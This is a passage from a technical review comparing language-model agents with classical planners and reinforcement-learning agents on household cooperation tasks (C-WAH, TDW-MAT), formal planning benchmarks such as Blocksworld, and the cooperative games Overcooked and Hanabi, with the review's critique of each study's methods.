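| One conventional planner, one CoELA agent | 59 | 94 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Two CoELA agents | 57 | 92 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

With symbolic observation, the simulator lists the objects in the agent's room, except those inside closed containers. With oracle perception, it labels every object in the camera image.

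Two CoELA agents did best in every column. The paper's headline efficiency improvement of more than 40% compares them with one conventional planner working alone. On TDW-MAT with oracle perception, the improvement is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.85, or 41%. Most of this gain comes from having a second agent of any kind, since two rule-based agents improve on one by 34% in the paper's figures.

The fairer comparison is between a pair of CoELA agents and a pair of conventional planners. On TDW-MAT, CoELA raises the share of delivered objects from 0.75 to 0.85. On C-WAH, it cuts the number of steps from 75 to 57, or by 24%, but by only 11% with camera images. Zhang and colleagues ran the conventional planners five times but each CoELA condition only once, because of the cost of GPT-4. The figure of 57 steps is therefore an average over just ten episodes. CoELA probably has a real advantage, since it leads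 in all four columns, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

Replacing just one of the two search-based planners with CoELA cut the steps from 75 to 59, nearly as large a gain as replacing both. So the advantage doesn't depend on two language models talking to each other, which fits the earlier finding that turning off messages between CoELA agents made little difference. The advantage more likely comes from knowing where things are usually kept in a home. TDW-MAT puts food mostly in kitchens and pens mostly in offices, and GPT-4 can use that regularity, while the rule-based planner explores at random. A programmer could have given the rule-based planner a list of likely rooms, but the study did not test this. Stronger hand-written planners also exist, such as PARTNR's heuristic expert, which uses privileged information about each task.

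CoELA also made mistakes that a few lines of code would prevent. It sometimes miscounted the remaining objects, and because its prompts left out distances, it could choose a search that seemed sensible but required a lot of walking.

### A barely trained policy and a fine-tuned model

Zhang and colleagues also tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the Multi-Agent Transformer, on TDW-MAT. A single network received both agents' observations, with every object already labelled, and chose actions for both. It delivered 15% of the objects, far fewer than one rule-based agent working alone.

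The policy chose among four ready-made actions: explore, go to the nearest target object, go to the nearest container, and go to the goal. Difficulty controlling movement therefore does not explain its lower score. The rule-based planner chose from almost the same list, so a policy that had learned to imitate the planner's rules should have scored close to it.

The small amount of training is a better explanation for the score of 0.15. Training lasted 200,000 frames, or about 67 full episodes, and rewards were rare. The Overcooked simulator that Zhang, Liang and colleagues used runs that many frames in about seven seconds, and a cooking game on a small grid is much easier to learn than a furnished house. The score shows that a small network could not learn this task from very little practice, but it is almost no evidence of how a well-trained policy would compare with CoELA.

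A second trained model, CoLLAMA, did much better. Zhang and colleagues first ran CoELA on the open-weight, 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Two such agents using their own perception delivered 0.53 of the objects, less than the 0.61 delivered by two rule-based agents. They then recorded CoELA running on GPT-4 in ten training episodes, selected 572 examples of good reasoning and communication by hand, and fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on them to produce CoLLAMA. With their own perception, CoLLAMA agents delivered 0.70 of the objects, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. With oracle perception, they delivered 0.80, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for the original LLaMA 2.

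The test homes had different floor plans from the training homes, so CoLLAMA had not just memorised routes. A few hundred good examples were enough to bring a much smaller model close to GPT-4 on this task. The low scores of the original LLaMA 2 also show that a language model planner can lose to simple rules when the model is weak.

### The argument that language models cannot plan soundly

CoELA picks one action at a time, and a poor choice usually wastes only some time. Formal planning tests are stricter because the model has to write a complete plan in advance, and a single impossible step makes the plan invalid. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists.

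*PlanBench* (2022) is the best-known set of such tests for language models. Much of the debate concerns one of its puzzles, Blocksworld, in which a hand moves labelled blocks one at a time to build a required arrangement. The moves interact, because a block placed too early may have to come off again. Researchers have repeatedly used 600 problems with three to five blocks, and a version called Mystery Blocksworld that disguises the names of the actions and relations but leaves the underlying problems unchanged. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report these scores without worked examples in the prompt:

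| Planner | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 100% | 100% |

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, which appeared before o1, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the general case against language models as planners. They argue that a language model cannot be carrying out a search that grows with the problem, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is. They also cite the results with disguised names, which make no difference to a conventional planner but reduced the models' scores to almost nothing. This suggests that the models were recalling plans similar to those in their training text instead of working out new ones.

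They also argue that a model cannot repair its plans by checking them itself. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one.

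Kambhampati and colleagues then explain why other studies had found language models to be good planners. A model can describe what a plan usually contains without assembling steps that work together. For example, it can produce a reasonable outline of a wedding without checking that any two parts are compatible. Some of the favourable studies also used tasks where the sub-goals hardly interact, or where mistakes are easy to undo. ALFWorld, the text-based household game, does have interacting sub-goals, but Kambhampati and colleagues say that studies such as ReAct largely avoided them.

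This criticism also applies to C-WAH and TDW-MAT. Carrying an apple to the table rarely prevents anyone from carrying the juice, and an agent that goes to the wrong room can walk back. CoELA's results are therefore compatible with the claim that the 2023 version of GPT-4 could not plan soundly. They show that a pair of agents can do well at fetching and carrying without sound planning.

### What reasoning models changed

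OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Such a model can spend more tokens on a harder problem, which weakened the argument from computation. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 was a new kind of system, but still found large gaps in its planning ability. On 110 longer Blocksworld problems, which need at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24%. When they made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. On ordinary problems, o1-preview took about 40 seconds each, compared with a quarter of a second for Fast Downward on a personal computer, and cost $42 per hundred problems.

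*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward and found that even the best still did not plan reliably. Newer models have done better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash on its own averaged 97% across four PlanBench domains, two of which used disguised or misleading names.

The strongest evidence comes from the much harder tasks used by Corrêa and colleagues, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best conventional planner. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the usual PlanBench set. They also checked whether the model was relying on memory. Even with random names, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so familiarity may have helped it there. But it never recognised the other four, and in those it lost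 only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved with ordinary names, which is hard to explain by recall alone.

The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best conventional planner solved 31. In the domain closest to a robot team, where several planetary rovers collect samples, take images and transmit data, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 tasks, while the conventional planner LAMA solved 34. In a domain where several vehicles deliver packages, Gemini solved 30 and LAMA solved 33. A central planner for a large team may therefore still do better with search if a complete formal description exists.

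Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan for Blocksworld problems where they could calculate it exactly. The search-based planner LAMA began to fail or return longer plans at about 25 goal blocks. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks but failed on others of similar size. It solved about 58% of the problems in this series and found a shortest plan for 21%.

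Bohnet and colleagues then put two goal blocks in each tower, so that retrieving one affected the other. Gemini solved about as many problems as before, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. This result matters for teamwork, where one agent's work often affects another's. The comparison with LAMA also depends on the time limit. Bohnet and colleagues gave the conventional planners 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues gave them 30 minutes.

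Language models still cannot guarantee that their plans are valid, although the broader claim that they cannot plan is out of date. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves proposed using separate programs to provide this guarantee. In their method, LLM-Modulo, the model suggests a plan, verifiers list its faults, and the model tries again until the plan passes. RoCo's geometric checks apply the same idea to robots. The combined system is sound if the verifiers are, but it is complete only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) used the method with o1 and found that reasoning models seemed to benefit more from the verifier's feedback than earlier models did.

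A second reply is that soundness guarantees less in a home than in a puzzle. A sound planner's plan is guaranteed to work only if the world matches the description the planner was given, and that description goes out of date whenever a partner moves something without the robot seeing. The robot then has to notice the failure and plan again, whatever kind of planner it uses.

### Letting a solver make the plan

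Another way to get valid plans is to have the language model write the formal problem and a conventional planner solve it. LLM+P, presented by Liu and colleagues in 2023, is the best-known early example. Here is an invented problem for Ana and Ben, the two robots from the earlier example, in simplified PDDL:

```
(:objects ana ben - robot
          plate_1 plate_2 cup_1 - item
          table sink - place)
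(:init (at plate_1 table) (at plate_2 table) (at cup_1 table)
       (free ana) (free ben))
(:goal (and (at plate_1 sink) (at plate_2 sink) (at cup_1 sink)))
```

The solver's only inputs are the domain file and the model's translation of the task. Its guarantee doesn't cover errors in that translation. If the model leaves cup_1 out of the goal, the solver returns a valid plan that leaves the cup on the table.

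Kambhampati and colleagues criticise this division of labour for using the language model only as a translator, although the model has also learned a lot about how homes work and what people prefer. The approach is also limited by the solver, which can handle only what the formal language can express and may take too long on large problems.

How much a solver helps depends on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a PDDL-based system raised the average PlanBench score from 77% to 92% for GPT-5-mini and from 75% to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 also improved a lot, reaching 100% in three of the four domains. But Gemini 3 Flash's scores with and without the system differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

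*EmboTeam* (Zeng, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to teams of two to four robots with different skills. For example, one robot may have to slice a tomato before another can put it in the fridge. For each step, the language model fills in a form with the robot that acts, the skill it uses, what must be true beforehand (the robot is holding a knife), what should be true afterwards (the tomato is sliced), and any signals the robot must wait for or send. A PDDL planner checks that each step is achievable, and a merging stage looks for conflicts, such as two robots needing the same knife.

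The program then turns the forms into a behaviour tree, which sets when each robot waits, acts or recovers. Before slicing the tomato, the first robot checks that it is holding the knife, and plans that part again if it is not. After slicing, it checks the result before sending the signal. The second robot waits until a shared record shows that the tomato is sliced.

Zeng and colleagues tested EmboTeam on 42 simulated household tasks, half of which consist of largely independent jobs and half of long chains where one robot's work depends on another's. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 55% of them, compared with 12% for LaMMA-P. LaMMA-P also combines a language model with a PDDL planner, so the gain cannot come simply from adding a solver. Removing parts of EmboTeam points to the checks during execution:

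| Version | Independent jobs | Dependent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71% | 38% |
| Without symbolic planning and merging | 43% | 19% |
| Without signals between robots | 48% | 10% |
| Without local recovery | 33% | 19% |
| Without any checking, recovery or signals during execution | 14% | 10% |

Each column covers only 21 tasks, so a difference of two or three tasks means little. The last row matches LaMMA-P's results exactly on all eight published measures, which suggests it may be LaMMA-P's own result and not a separate run. But removing recovery alone reduced success on independent jobs by more than half. As with LLaMAR's corrector, much of the benefit comes from handling failures after the robots have started to act.

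*Anticipate & Collab* (Singh, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a narrower role. The model predicts which household chores are coming next, and Fast Downward plans all of them together for a robot and a person. If the next chores are cooking eggs and serving breakfast, for example, the robot can bring the juice on the same trip as the eggs. Eleven people were asked to make the same predictions. Claude 3's predictions overlapped with their most common answers by 86% in a household with orderly habits and by 71% in one that dealt with chores as they came up.

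In simulation, planning jointly for the robot and the person reduced total execution time by 2% to 25% compared with planning for each separately. The reduction depended on where the robot and person started and which of them moved faster. When the simulated person failed to pick something up, the system replanned and reached the goal in every trial.

These results come from a setting that is easy for a solver. The robot had full information about the home and an accurate list of everything that it and the person could do. Someone had to write that list of 88 actions. The planner also minimised the summed cost of both actors' actions, not the time to finish. In the earlier example with chores of 4, 3 and 3 minutes, the sum is 10 minutes whether one agent does all the work or two agents share it and finish in 6. A planner that considers only the sum would rank the two plans equally.

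### Search guided by a language model's guesses

In *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) presented a search-based planner that uses a language model only to estimate how many useful objects remain undiscovered and where they are likely to be. They tested it on altered versions of C-WAH and TDW-MAT. In half of the episodes, some objects need two agents to carry them, and the agents learn this only when they try to pick one up.

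The model rates the plausibility of each possible place from 0 to 4. Ordinary code converts each rating ℓ into a weight of 2^ℓ, then divides each weight by the total to get a probability. Suppose a juice carton is missing, and the model gives the fridge a 4, a kitchen cupboard a 3 and the bathroom cabinet a 0. The weights are 16, 8 and 1, so the probabilities are 64%, 32% and 4%. If an agent opens the fridge and finds no juice, the code removes the fridge and rescales the rest, which gives the cupboard 89% and the bathroom cabinet 11%.

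The planner then considers up to six joint plans, such as one agent carrying a plate while the other checks the cupboard. It samples eight arrangements of the missing objects from the probabilities and estimates each plan's cost in all eight, using A* search for the transport. It generally prefers the plan with the lowest average cost, with some allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. The agents share what they find and replan when something important changes.

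Cai and colleagues compared this planner with four language model systems from the previous section, all using GPT-4o mini. The success rates below allow 200 seconds of simulated time per episode on C-WAH and 20 seconds on TDW-MAT:

| System | C-WAH: ordinary | C-WAH: two-agent objects | TDW-MAT: ordinary | TDW-MAT: two-agent objects | Tokens per episode (C-WAH / TDW-MAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
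| Discovery-probability planner | 100% | 99.3% | 70.8% | 58.3% | 7,000 / 1,400 |
| PCE | 100% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 45.8% | 112,000 / 1.2 million |
| REVECA | 100% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 37.5% | 255,000 / 1.0 million |
| CoELA | 99.3% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 25.0% | 141,000 / 486,000 |
| CoTS | 99.3% | 42.7% | 70.8% | 25.0% | 140,000 / 2.8 million |

The new planner's clearest advantage is on C-WAH with two-agent objects. The advantage is in speed rather than success rate, since CoELA also succeeded in every episode when it had 600 seconds. On the C-WAH episodes that all five systems completed, the new planner took 20% less time than PCE, the next fastest.

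The TDW-MAT results are less conclusive because each percentage comes from 24 episodes, run once. With two-agent objects, the new planner completed 14 episodes and PCE completed 11. On ordinary tasks, the new planner completed 17 and PCE completed 20. Cai and colleagues also had to adapt the four rival systems to the new rules about carrying objects together, which may have affected their scores.

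The difference in computation is much larger. The new planner called the language model two or three times per episode, while the others called it between 73 and 1,328 times on average. The reported times exclude the time that the models and the search take to compute, which is one of the main practical drawbacks of an agent that calls a language model before every action.

Together with the 2023 results, these tests suggest that CoELA's lead over search-based planners may have depended partly on how little those planners knew about homes. A search algorithm with a language model's estimates of where things are can match or beat agents that leave most choices to a small language model. The study did not include a frontier model, which might use its knowledge better when choosing actions directly.

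Cai and colleagues also tried a version of their planner that committed to a single guess about each missing object's location. It completed every C-WAH episode within 600 seconds, but took 134 seconds on average instead of 95. Considering several possible locations therefore seems to help, although the two versions also differed in other ways. The paper reports no results for a version that rated every location equally, so it is unclear how much of the planner's success comes from the language model's knowledge and how much from the search.

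## Comparisons with reinforcement learning in cooperative games

The Multi-Agent Transformer received too little training in the household tests to show how well reinforcement learning can perform. Games run fast enough to train a policy for millions of steps, and researchers have trained strong agents for cooperative games, particularly Overcooked and Hanabi.

### What the two games require

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving hatch. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and an episode usually lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Most studies use the same five layouts:

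- **Cramped Room.** Both cooks can do every job, but they get in each other's way.
- **Asymmetric Advantages.** Each cook has a complete kitchen, but the distances differ, so the pair does best if each cook specialises.
- **Coordination Ring.** The cooks share a narrow ring-shaped corridor and block each other if they go round in opposite directions.
- **Forced Coordination.** One cook can reach the onions and plates and the other can reach the pots and the hatch, so they have to pass everything across a counter.
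- **Counter Circuit.** This is a longer ring around a central counter. Passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, with 50 cards in five colours. The team tries to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out every card of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and recovers one with each discard. Three wrong plays end the game.

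Because tokens are scarce, a good hint has to convey more than its literal content. Suppose Ana and Ben, the robots from the earlier examples, are playing, and nobody has started the red pile. Ana tells Ben that his third card is red. It could be any red card, but Ana would have little reason to mention a red 4 so early, so Ben can infer that it is the red 1 and play it. But if Ana uses colour hints to mark cards worth keeping, Ben may play the wrong card and lose one of the team's three lives.

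Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can divide up work and move around a partner they can see. Hanabi has no physical space, but it tests whether a player can work out what its partner knows and intends. A robot needs the same ability to guess why someone left a plate on the counter.

### How researchers train the learned agents

The simplest learned baseline is self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy.

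To measure how much a policy depends on a familiar partner, researchers train it twice from different random starting points. Let A₁ and A₂ be the two players from the first run and B₁ and B₂ those from the second, and let *J*(*x*, *y*) be the average score when *x* plays with *y*:

Self-play score of the first run = *J*(A₁, A₂)

Cross-play score of the two runs = ½ [*J*(A₁, B₂) + *J*(B₁, A₂)]

A cross-play score far below the self-play score means that the two runs have settled on incompatible habits. Most of the other methods try to prevent this by changing the training partner:

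| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Population-based training | Trains several policies with one another and replaces weak ones with altered copies of better ones |
| Fictitious co-play | Trains an agent with a fixed set of self-play agents, including earlier and less skilled versions of them |
| Behaviour cloning | Trains a network to imitate recorded human play, without using a reward |
| PPO with a human proxy | Trains an agent with a behaviour-cloned partner |
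| Hidden-utility self-play | Creates partners with preferences of their own, such as a liking for putting onions on counters, then trains an agent with them |
| Other-play | Relabels interchangeable features, such as card colours, so that private codes based on them stop working |

Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At level 1, the agent treats those moves as if a random player had made them, so a hint conveys only its literal content and no private code can develop. At level 2, it treats them as the moves of a level-1 player, which allows some inferences about why the partner gave a particular hint. Each further level builds on the previous one. Separate training runs tend to produce compatible play because they all start from the same random player.

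### GPT-4-turbo paired with itself

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in both games without training them on either. The prompt contained the rules, a description of the current state and a list of available actions, and a program carried out the model's choice. The first three columns of scores in the table below come from that paper's Overcooked study. The last column comes from *OvercookedV2*, which trained newer PPO agents in a different implementation of the game.

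| Kitchen | PPO self-play | Population-based training | GPT-4-turbo | Newer PPO self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 199 | 217 | 173 | 259 |
| Coordination Ring | 191 | 174 | 140 | 214 |
| Forced Coordination | 152 | 170 | 180 | 199 |
| Counter Circuit | 122 | 140 | 160 | 163 |

GPT-4-turbo also led on the fifth kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, with 260 points, so it beat the trained agents of the time on three of the five kitchens. Its lead on Forced Coordination was half a soup per episode. The newer PPO agents scored higher than GPT-4-turbo on all five kitchens, including 278 on Asymmetric Advantages. Differences between the two implementations may explain some of this gap, but GPT-4-turbo's wins were probably due partly to weak baselines.

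In Hanabi, three learned agents scored between 23.9 and 24.1, while GPT-4-turbo scored 13.3 and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 1.3. GPT-4-turbo's score depended on two extra model calls, one to interpret the partner's last move and one to check that the chosen action would not be disastrous. Without the first call it scored 10.3, and with neither it lost all three lives in every game and scored 4.3.

Agashe and colleagues also wrote 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 difficult moments in Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games. In one question, a cook is about to put the third onion in a pot, and the model must identify its partner's next action. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the surroundings, but no model reached 40% on the joint planning questions, which required choosing the best next action for the team. Some open-weight models did worse than random guessing.

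A joint-planning question is essentially the same as the one the model answers at every turn of a game. GPT-4-turbo probably did better in Overcooked than on the questions because most moments in the game are easier than the ones the researchers picked. Many of its choices in the game depend only on the state of the pots and where objects are.

### Play with unfamiliar partners

The ranking in Hanabi changed when Agashe and colleagues replaced each agent's usual partner with one trained by off-belief learning. The learned agent in this test was the Simplified Action Decoder, which trains by self-play:

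| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a level-1 partner | With a level-4 partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.7 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

Each score is an average over just three games, and GPT-4-turbo's rise from 13.7 to 15.0 is well within the margin of error. The rise could also reflect its new partner, which was a much better player than another GPT-4-turbo. The more reliable finding is that the self-play agent lost more than half its score while GPT-4-turbo lost little or nothing. But self-play is known to produce private conventions. Researchers designed off-belief learning to avoid such conventions, but this test used it only to supply the partners and did not compare it with GPT-4-turbo.

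In Overcooked, the unfamiliar partner was a human proxy made by behaviour cloning. The scores below are averages of the two starting positions:

| Kitchen | Behaviour cloning | PPO with a human proxy | Hidden-utility self-play | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 107 | 160 | – | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 137 | 126 | 259 | 190 |
| Coordination Ring | 65 | 128 | 160 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | 26 | 68 | – | 100 |
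| Counter Circuit | 41 | 64 | 107 | 120 |

GPT-4-turbo matched or beat PPO trained with a human proxy in every kitchen. It scored far below hidden-utility self-play on Asymmetric Advantages, but their scores differed by less than the points for one soup in the other two kitchens where they were compared. GPT-4-turbo played only one episode from each position, so a gap of 10 or 13 points means very little.

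### ProAgent against five learned methods

*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a language model agent designed for playing Overcooked with unfamiliar partners. The agent cannot send messages. Before each choice, the model analyses the scene, predicts what its partner intends and picks a skill, such as filling a plate with soup. If the prediction proves wrong, the program corrects it in the model's memory. If the skill is impossible, the model must identify the missing precondition and choose again.

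The researchers compared ProAgent with self-play, population-based training, fictitious co-play and two more recent population methods, MEP and COLE. They paired the six agents with one another in both positions and ran five episodes per pair. The table compares ProAgent's average with the highest average among the five learned agents:

| Kitchen | First player: best learned agent | First player: ProAgent | Second player: best learned agent | Second player: ProAgent |
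|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 196 | 197 | 196 | 194 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 201 | 229 | 184 | 230 |
| Coordination Ring | 169 | 175 | 159 | 183 |
| Forced Coordination | 45 | 50 | 62 | 31 |
| Counter Circuit | 96 | 126 | 101 | 129 |

ProAgent had the highest average score in eight of the ten combinations of kitchen and player position, though several of its leads were small compared with the variation between episodes. Its clearest successes were on Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. As second player on Forced Coordination, it did worse than four of the five learned agents. When paired with human proxies, it did best in four of the five kitchens and improved on the best earlier method by more than 10% on average.

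Predicting the partner's intentions seems to have helped a little. In Cramped Room, ProAgent scored 204 with both the analysis and the prediction, 184 without the prediction and 100 without either. But some of ProAgent's flexibility came from its controller, which is ordinary code that turns skills into moves. The controller finds another route when a partner is in the way, and moves at random when the model has no clear goal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that these random moves help break the deadlocks that trained agents get into. A self-play agent with the same controller might have got stuck less often too.

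### Unequal conditions

In Overcooked, a PPO agent chooses every step, while a language model agent chooses from a menu of actions such as "place onion in cooker 0" and a controller uses a search algorithm to find the path. The prompts in *LLM-Coordination* also listed the distance to every useful object and marked the ones that the partner was blocking. None of these studies included a PPO agent trained with the same menu and controller, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the language model.

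This difficulty does not arise in Hanabi, where every type of agent takes a single action per turn. It is also the game in which the language models did much worse than the learned agents, even though Agashe and colleagues included the next playable card of each colour in the prompt after finding that models often miscounted.

Language models also receive the rules in words. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a ProAgent prompt for a burrito kitchen includes both recipes, which ingredients need chopping and cooking, and the fact that the first order on the list earns a bonus. A policy trained from reward has to learn all of this by trial and error. Accepting rules in words is a real advantage of language models for a household robot, whereas path-finding code could help any kind of agent.

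*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) left one language model agent out of its comparison because that agent could chat with its partner and played a version of the cooking game with chopping, order deadlines and fires. Any difference in score would have reflected those features as well as the quality of the agent's decisions.

Speed is the most serious omission from these comparisons for real teams. Agashe and colleagues report that their language model agents were much slower than the learned ones and unsuitable for real-time use. If a kitchen runs at six steps per second and a model takes two seconds to respond, its partner has made 12 moves by then. Most studies hide this delay by pausing the simulation until the model responds. *DuoCook* (2026), a visual cooking test with 20 kitchens, still does this for models such as GPT-6 Astra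 and Claude Opus 5. It also runs each model only once per kitchen and condition, and uses the same model to control both cooks.

### Why the original Overcooked is a weak test

Even under equal conditions, the original Overcooked may reveal little about coordination. *OvercookedV2* argues that self-play agents fail with new partners in that game mainly because they encounter unfamiliar situations, not because their strategies conflict.

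A small guessing game shows how agents trained by self-play can fail with new partners. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, and lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and has to name the animal. He can always get it right by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed. But self-play agents learn only the bulbs that their own partner tends to light, so they fail when a new partner presses a different button. To avoid this, Bob only needs wider experience, which he can get by training with a partner who presses buttons at random.

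To test whether the same was true of Overcooked, the researchers trained ten PPO agents in the normal way and ten more that began their practice episodes in a wide range of situations. They collected these situations by pairing agents from different runs, but each agent still trained only with itself. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play to begin with. The other three kitchens gave these results:

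| Kitchen | Normal training: self-play | Normal training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts almost eliminated the gap on Forced Coordination and greatly improved cross-play on the other two layouts. Gaps of 71 and 44 points remained on those two, so unfamiliar situations may not be the whole explanation. Still, a large part of a language model's advantage over self-play agents in Overcooked could come from handling unfamiliar situations better, such as a plate in an unusual place. That robustness is useful in a robot, but it is different from inferring a partner's intentions.

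Agents in Overcooked may not need to infer much about their partners. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a language model agent that estimates how deeply its partner is reasoning about others. When the partner was a simple planner or an agent from population-based training, it gave 55% to 93% of the weight to the possibility that the partner was not trying to predict anyone's behaviour.

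The new version of the game makes communication necessary. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes, and in some layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make. A wrong delivery can cost points. In one simple layout, self-play agents scored 145 with their own partner and −81 with partners from other runs. Varied starts raised the score with partners from other runs only to −55. When a cook used an ingredient on the counter as a private signal, its new partner often stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

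*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in another version of Overcooked, where two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without communicating. Agents trained together succeeded every time with their training partners and 18.75% of the time with other partners. Some pairs failed even when both agents had learned to prefer the same recipe.

Reinforcement learning can largely overcome this problem with a different training schedule. Biswas and colleagues first trained partners to adapt to a set of fixed policies, then froze those partners and trained the main agent with them. Because the partners were no longer learning, the agent could not develop a private code with them. It learned to commit to a recipe first and let its partner follow. With new adaptive partners, it succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with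 fixed-policy partners.

### Hanabi with newer models

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built more realistic partners for Hanabi. They trained networks to imitate more than 147,000 online games between people who used the H-group conventions, a published collection of agreements about what hints mean. They then improved the networks by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. In two-player games, networks trained only by imitation lost all three lives 11–18% of the time, while those also trained by self-play did so in at most 0.1% of games.

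A game in which the team loses all its lives counts as zero here. The table gives the main two-player results with the human proxies:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 |
| PPO with a behaviour-cloned partner | 19.4 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 19 |
| PPO self-play | 10.2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.9 | 0 |
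| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored below even the plain self-play agent, with a score of zero in at least half of its games. It did better with three players, averaging 14.6 with the conventions, slightly above the 14.0 of the best learned agent tested. But the three-player test did not include off-belief learning, and DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

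*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models, each teamed with copies of itself. The best reasoning models, including o3 and Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points, while non-reasoning models scored below 10. The strongest search-based agents scored above 23, a learned agent called R3D2 scored at least 20 with two to four players, and experienced human players scored roughly 18 to 23.

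The reasoning models did best when the game engine listed what each player could deduce from earlier hints. When they had to track this in their own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 points lower. So part of their difficulty was remembering the state of the game, which a simple program can do without error.

These scores are not directly comparable with those from the human proxy test, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points when it ran out of lives. A team that lost its last life after playing 15 correct cards scored 15 instead of zero. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in their two-player games, but the difference from 5.4 in the human proxy test reflects the scoring rule as well as the change of partner.

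In the same study, replacing one agent in a team of o4-mini agents with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points, putting it between the scores of the two unmixed teams. Agents trained by self-play usually do much worse in mixed teams. The test covered only one pair of models, but the result fits the earlier finding that language models rarely depend on private conventions.

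### Language models that write the policy

By late 2026, using language models to write programs that play the game had changed the comparison. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours to write a program, run the program with a copy of itself and revise it based on the results. Each model received the rules and instructions to make its program work with independently written partners, but had no access to those partners' code, the simulator's source code or the internet. The finished program played without calling the language model.

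This removes several of the earlier problems. The programs respond quickly and receive only what their own player can observe, and they played 1,024 games with each partner. The table shows cross-play scores on the six OvercookedV2 layouts. The learned column gives the best of four methods: self-play, self-play with varied starts, other-play and fictitious co-play.

| Layout | What the pair has to do | Best learned method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
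|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | Infer the recipe from the partner's choice of ingredients | 112 | 191 | 196 |
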